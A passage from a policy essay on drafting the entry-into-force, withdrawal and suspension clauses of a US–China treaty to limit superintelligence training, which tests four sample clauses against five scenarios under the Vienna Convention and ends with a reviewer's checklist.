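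**If the treaty lapses**, a state that leaves returns to an open race worth 1, so a government satisfied with the treaty has no reason to leave. This rule applies the reasoning behind the entry condition for as long as the treaty lasts. However, it lets either power threaten to end the treaty unless the others renegotiate. A lapse would also end inspections and the ban on selling chips to outsiders just when a major power was about to resume training. The Netherlands, for instance, would no longer have a treaty duty to withhold chip-making machines from the state that left.

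**If only the training limit is suspended**, the departing state gains no head start and still loses its access to chips. The remaining power can also choose not to race, so, as with ratification, a state that expects its rival to be too frightened to race may leave anyway. No termination rule can prevent this, but continued chip controls would at least slow the departing state down.

Suspension is the best of the three, and both naval treaties contain parts of it. The Washington treaty let a power at war suspend most of its duties, while the others consulted on what to change. Some duties continued even then, including a ban on turning scrapped ships back into warships. The 1936 treaty limited each party's response to what an outsider's building made necessary. An AI treaty could combine these ideas:

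"If the People's Republic of China or the United States of America gives notice of withdrawal, the parties shall meet within 14 days. From the date the withdrawal takes effect, the other of those two states may exceed the training limit as far as it considers necessary to match the withdrawing state. All other obligations continue."

The conference would meet while both countries were still observing the limit and giving inspectors access. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can take back its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the talks could end with no state leaving. A government could abuse this by giving notice repeatedly to win concessions. To discourage that, the treaty could require a state that takes back a notice to wait two years before giving another.

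Twelve months is a reasonable notice period under this rule, because a longer notice holds the departing state to the limit for longer. But if that state resumes training early or shuts out inspectors, the suspension should begin within days. Article 65 of the convention normally requires three months' warning before a party suspends a treaty over a breach, except in cases of special urgency, so the AI treaty should set its own shorter period.

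Even this rule carries a serious risk, because it frees the remaining power to restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, and matching a rival's AI programme is more dangerous than matching its battleships. The alternative is for that power to stay halted while its rival builds superintelligence, which few governments would promise in advance.

### A ratification withdrawn before the treaty starts

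A required state may also withdraw its ratification before the treaty enters into force, as Russia did with the nuclear test ban treaty. The Vienna Convention has no specific rule on such withdrawals, so drafters should write their own.

The clause should count only ratifications that have not been withdrawn when the last required state ratifies. Suppose the United States ratifies in March and withdraws its ratification in September, and China ratifies in November. Under the sample clause given earlier, the treaty takes effect after both states "have deposited" their ratifications. That could be read to mean that the treaty takes effect once China ratifies, because the United States had already deposited its ratification. Adding "and neither has withdrawn its ratification" would rule out that reading.

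States should be free to withdraw a ratification until the last required one arrives. This makes it less risky to ratify first, since a government that has waited for years can take its ratification back. Once the last one arrives, all of them should become final. Otherwise, if the treaty had a 30-day wait before entry into force, a state could demand concessions during those days by threatening to withdraw. With no wait, the treaty would enter into force at once, and a state that wanted to leave would have to use the exit clause. If a withdrawal and the last ratification arrive on the same day, the depositary should go by which it received first.

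The treaty must also cover duties that began at signature. A state can end provisional application by announcing that it will not join, but a state that withdraws its ratification and keeps its signature has not clearly said so. If the United States and China had both accepted a temporary training limit and one then withdrew its ratification, the other would not know whether the limit still applied. The treaty should provide that if either withdraws its ratification, the limit ends for both after a short, fixed notice period.

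## Test draft clauses against possible events

Faults in an entry-into-force clause can go unnoticed until a government does something the drafters did not expect. Drafters can look for these faults with little effort by writing out the clause and working through what would happen if, say, China signed the treaty and then did nothing.

### Four clauses

Suppose that Annex 1 of a superintelligence treaty lists ten states: China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Clause A requires only the two leading powers:

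> This Treaty shall enter into force on the day on which the People's Republic of China and the United States of America have both deposited instruments of ratification.

Clause B follows the nuclear test ban and requires the whole list:

> This Treaty shall enter into force on the day on which all ten States listed in Annex 1 have deposited instruments of ratification.

Clause C is a compute-weighted threshold:

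> This Treaty shall enter into force on the day on which States that together hold at least 80 per cent of the AI computing capacity recorded in Annex 2, as it stood on 1 January 2026, have deposited instruments of ratification.

Clause D combines a short list with a flexible one, and adds duties that start early:

> 1. This Treaty shall enter into force on the day the following have deposited instruments of ratification: (a) the People's Republic of China and the United States of America; and (b) any five of the other States listed in Annex 1.
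>
> 2. From signature until this Treaty enters into force for it, each signatory shall notify the others of large training runs, deposit a sealed declaration of its AI chips, and withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from States that have not signed. A signatory may end these duties by giving the Depositary 60 days' notice.
>
> 3. If this Treaty is not in force 12 months after it opens for signature, the Depositary shall convene the States that have ratified it. They may, by a two-thirds majority, lower the number in paragraph 1(b), but they may not change paragraph 1(a).

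The notices of training runs come from the staged route that MIRI outlines. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* suggests two more duties that would be easy to start at signature: a hotline between national leaders, and a tested plan for halting a dangerous training run quickly. The conference in paragraph 3 resembles the test ban treaty's conferences, which the UN Secretary-General convenes as depositary (CTBTO, *Article XIV Conferences*), but unlike them it can make changes.

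All four clauses also need this sentence:

> An instrument counts towards this Article only if it contains no reservation and the State has not withdrawn it.

A reservation is a statement that excludes or changes part of a treaty for the state making it. The United Nations' Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Suppose China ratified with a reservation that exempted its military data centres. Under the convention's general rule, its ratification would take effect once one other ratifying state accepted the reservation, and a state that raises no objection within twelve months normally counts as accepting it. A stricter rule covers some treaties with few negotiating states, but the depositary would have to decide whether it applied. Without the extra sentence, China might therefore satisfy Clause A while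 exempting the sites that worry the United States most.

### Five events

In each test, all ten states have signed, and every listed state ratifies unless otherwise stated. The shares for Clause C are the invented ones used earlier: 70 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 3 each for five other listed states. The remaining three, including the Netherlands, have almost none.

1. The United States ratifies, but China only signs.
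2. The United States and China ratify, but the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, refuses.
3. An unlisted state becomes a leading AI developer while ratification is pending, and stays out.
4. China ratifies, then withdraws its ratification before the United States has ratified.
5. Nine of the ten states ratify within a year.

The last column lists whoever is keeping the treaty out of force or, if it is in force, each state that could have blocked it alone by not ratifying. The table leaves out signatories' weak duty under general treaty law not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

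| Event | Clause | In force? | Who is bound | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. China only signs | A | No | Nobody | China |
| | B | No | Nobody | China |
| | C | Yes | All but China | United States |
| | D | No | All ten, by the limited duties only | China |
| 2. The Netherlands refuses | A | Yes | All but the Netherlands | United States or China |
| | B | No | Nobody | The Netherlands |
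| | C | Yes | All but the Netherlands | United States |
| | D | Yes | Nine fully; the Netherlands by the limited duties | United States or China |
| 3. An unlisted state reaches the frontier | A | Yes | The ten, not the newcomer | United States or China |
| | B | Yes | The ten, not the newcomer | Any of the ten |
| | C | Yes | The ten, not the newcomer | United States |
| | D | Yes | The ten, not the newcomer | United States or China |
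| 4. China withdraws its ratification | A | No | Nobody | China |
| | B | No | Nobody | China |
| | C | Yes | All but China | United States |
| | D | No | All ten, by the limited duties only | China |
| 5. Nine of ten ratify | A | Yes, unless the United States or China is missing | The nine, if in force | United States or China |
| | B | No | Nobody | Whichever state is missing |
| | C | Yes, unless the United States is missing | The nine, if in force | United States |
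| | D | Yes, unless the United States or China is missing | The nine fully, if in force; otherwise all ten by the limited duties | United States or China |

The first event is quite likely. Governments readily endorse texts on AI when doing so has few consequences. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The United States has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the only known ratification so far is the EU's.

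### How Clause C starts without China

An 80 per cent threshold can be met without China, because the United States and any four of the five states with 3 per cent together reach 82 per cent. On the October 2026 estimates, the United States has 72 per cent and six other states have 3 per cent each, so the United States and any three of those six would reach 81 per cent.

The order of ratification then matters. Suppose the United States ratifies first, hoping that China will follow. Four more governments with 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power between them could then bring the treaty into force, and the United States would have to halt while China carried on. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, so the United States would stay bound for a year after deciding to leave. They estimate that China might catch up in around six months, though newer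 estimates are closer to a year. To be safe, the United States would have to ratify last, or track the ratifying states' total computing power and withdraw its ratification before the treaty came into force.

Clause C protects China from being bound alone, because without the United States all the other states together hold only 30 per cent. It does not protect the United States, which would probably notice this during the negotiations.

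The fourth event reveals a variant of the same fault. If China withdrew its ratification the day before the United States deposited its own, the American deposit would still bring the treaty into force under Clause C, but not under Clauses A, B or D.

Comparing the odds can hide this problem. As before, we assume that each of the ten states has an independent 0.9 chance of ratifying, and we ignore the conference in Clause D.

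| Clause | In force with both powers | In force without China | Not in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |

The treaty is most likely to enter into force under Clause C, with a probability of 0.89. But Clause C's entire advantage over Clause A comes from cases where the treaty starts without China, so a drafter who compared only the probabilities of entry into force would choose the wrong clause.

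### What the longer lists add

Clause B fails in four of the five events. It works only in the third, because all ten states happen to ratify. In the second event, the Dutch government alone could delay a treaty that nine other governments had accepted.

Drafters can lengthen a list like this without noticing how much they are lowering the treaty's chance of entering into force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes for the sake of analysis that NATO's members and China sign an agreement. That is a reasonable picture of a successful treaty, but if a clause required all 33 states to ratify, the same 0.9 chance for each would give the treaty a 3 per cent chance of entering into force.

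Clause D does better in both events. If China only signs, the United States at least receives notice of large Chinese training runs, and both governments have sealed declarations on file. In the second event, the Netherlands refuses to ratify but keeps withholding chip-making machines from states that have not signed. Either government could end its duties with 60 days' notice, and neither benefit stops anyone from training a larger model.

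The requirement for five other states could be met without Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, the three of the eight candidates that matter for making chips. Ratification by the other five, France, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, would be enough. To protect the chip supply, a drafter would have to reserve some of the five places for chip-making states, as the seabed mining agreement reserved places for developed states.

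The requirement can also delay the treaty. Suppose the United States, China and four other states ratify in the first month, and the rest stall. Entry into force could take up to 11 more months, until a conference can lower the number. If the chance of reaching each forecaster's milestone is the same every day, as assumed earlier, the chance of reaching it within 12 months is about 10 per cent on Ege Erdil's forecast and 31 to 60 per cent on the AI Futures Project's. Within 90 days, the chance is 2 to 3 per cent on Erdil's forecast and 9 to 20 per cent on the AI Futures Project's.

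If the second paragraph of Clause D were added to Clause A, the result in all five events would be the same as under Clause D, and the treaty would never have to wait for a fifth state. Clause D as written is preferable only if the two powers want proof of wider support before they halt, or if other governments will not accept a clause that mentions only two states.

### The newcomer that no clause can handle

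In the third event, the treaty enters into force under all four clauses. The newcomer cannot block it, which is good, but is not bound by it and could defeat it. Until the last ratification arrives, the United States can block the treaty under any of the clauses by withholding its ratification if it thinks the newcomer makes a halt too dangerous. China can do so under A, B and D.

Once the treaty is in force, the members' protection depends on its other articles. Finke considers a similar case in which an outsider that was far behind gets enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such facility so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends that members be able to leave on four months' notice. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, so members that gave notice on the first day of construction would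 still be bound for eight months after the outsider had finished. The global compute cap draft requires six months' notice, which would leave them bound for two months after.

Four months may still be too long if the training limit is low. Finke assumes a limit close to what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, but the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations is much lower. About a thousand H100 chips could perform that many operations in a month at 40 per cent of their top speed, and would have cost roughly $31 million in 2025. An outsider could probably install that many chips in an existing building. The members would still have their older and larger models, but no notice period would be short enough to let them respond to such a project in time, so controls on chip sales would have to stop it.

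General treaty law is an unreliable fallback. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely case for Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on changed circumstances. But that article covers only unforeseen changes, and negotiators who have tested their clause against this event have plainly foreseen it. The treaty should provide for the case itself:

> If inspectors confirm that a State outside this Treaty is training AI above the limit, the People's Republic of China and the United States of America may jointly raise the limit as far as necessary to match that State's training. All other obligations continue.

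The 1936 naval treaty had a similar rule for ships built by outsiders, but it let each party act on its own judgement. Requiring a joint decision prevents either power from using a minor foreign project as an excuse to resume racing. However, if one power felt threatened and the other refused to agree, the threatened power would have to rely on its right to withdraw.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can test any draft clause with five questions.

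1. **Who can block alone?** Remove each state in turn, assume that all the others ratify, and see whether they satisfy the condition. Two states can block alone under A and D, ten under B and one under C. A low number is not enough by itself, because the one state under C should have been two.

2. **Who can block together?** Look for the smallest group whose refusal would defeat the condition. Under C, China and any two of the states with 3 per cent can do it, because together they hold 21 per cent. Under D, any four of the eight other states can. Then repeat the exercise with one state already refusing. If China stays out under C, any two of the five small holders can block, although all five together could not do so before.

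3. **Can the treaty start without a state that could defeat it?** Remove the United States and then China, and let everyone else ratify. If the treaty takes effect in either case, as it does under C without China, the clause fails. The reviewer should also check that a ratification with reservations, or one that a state has withdrawn, does not count.

4. **What applies in the meantime?** List the duties that begin at signature, who can end them and how quickly. Check what happens to AI models that developers train while the treaty is pending. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally does not cover acts completed before it entered into force. A training run finished the day before would not be a breach, and if the treaty is meant to make developers shut down the resulting model, it should state this explicitly.

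5. **Who can change the condition, and can they do it before entry into force?** Look for the power in the entry-into-force article, since the ordinary amendment procedure is not available until later, and check what it can change. Check the voting rule too. Under D, if the United States, China and four others have ratified, those four could lower the number against the wishes of both powers. Requiring both powers' votes would prevent this.
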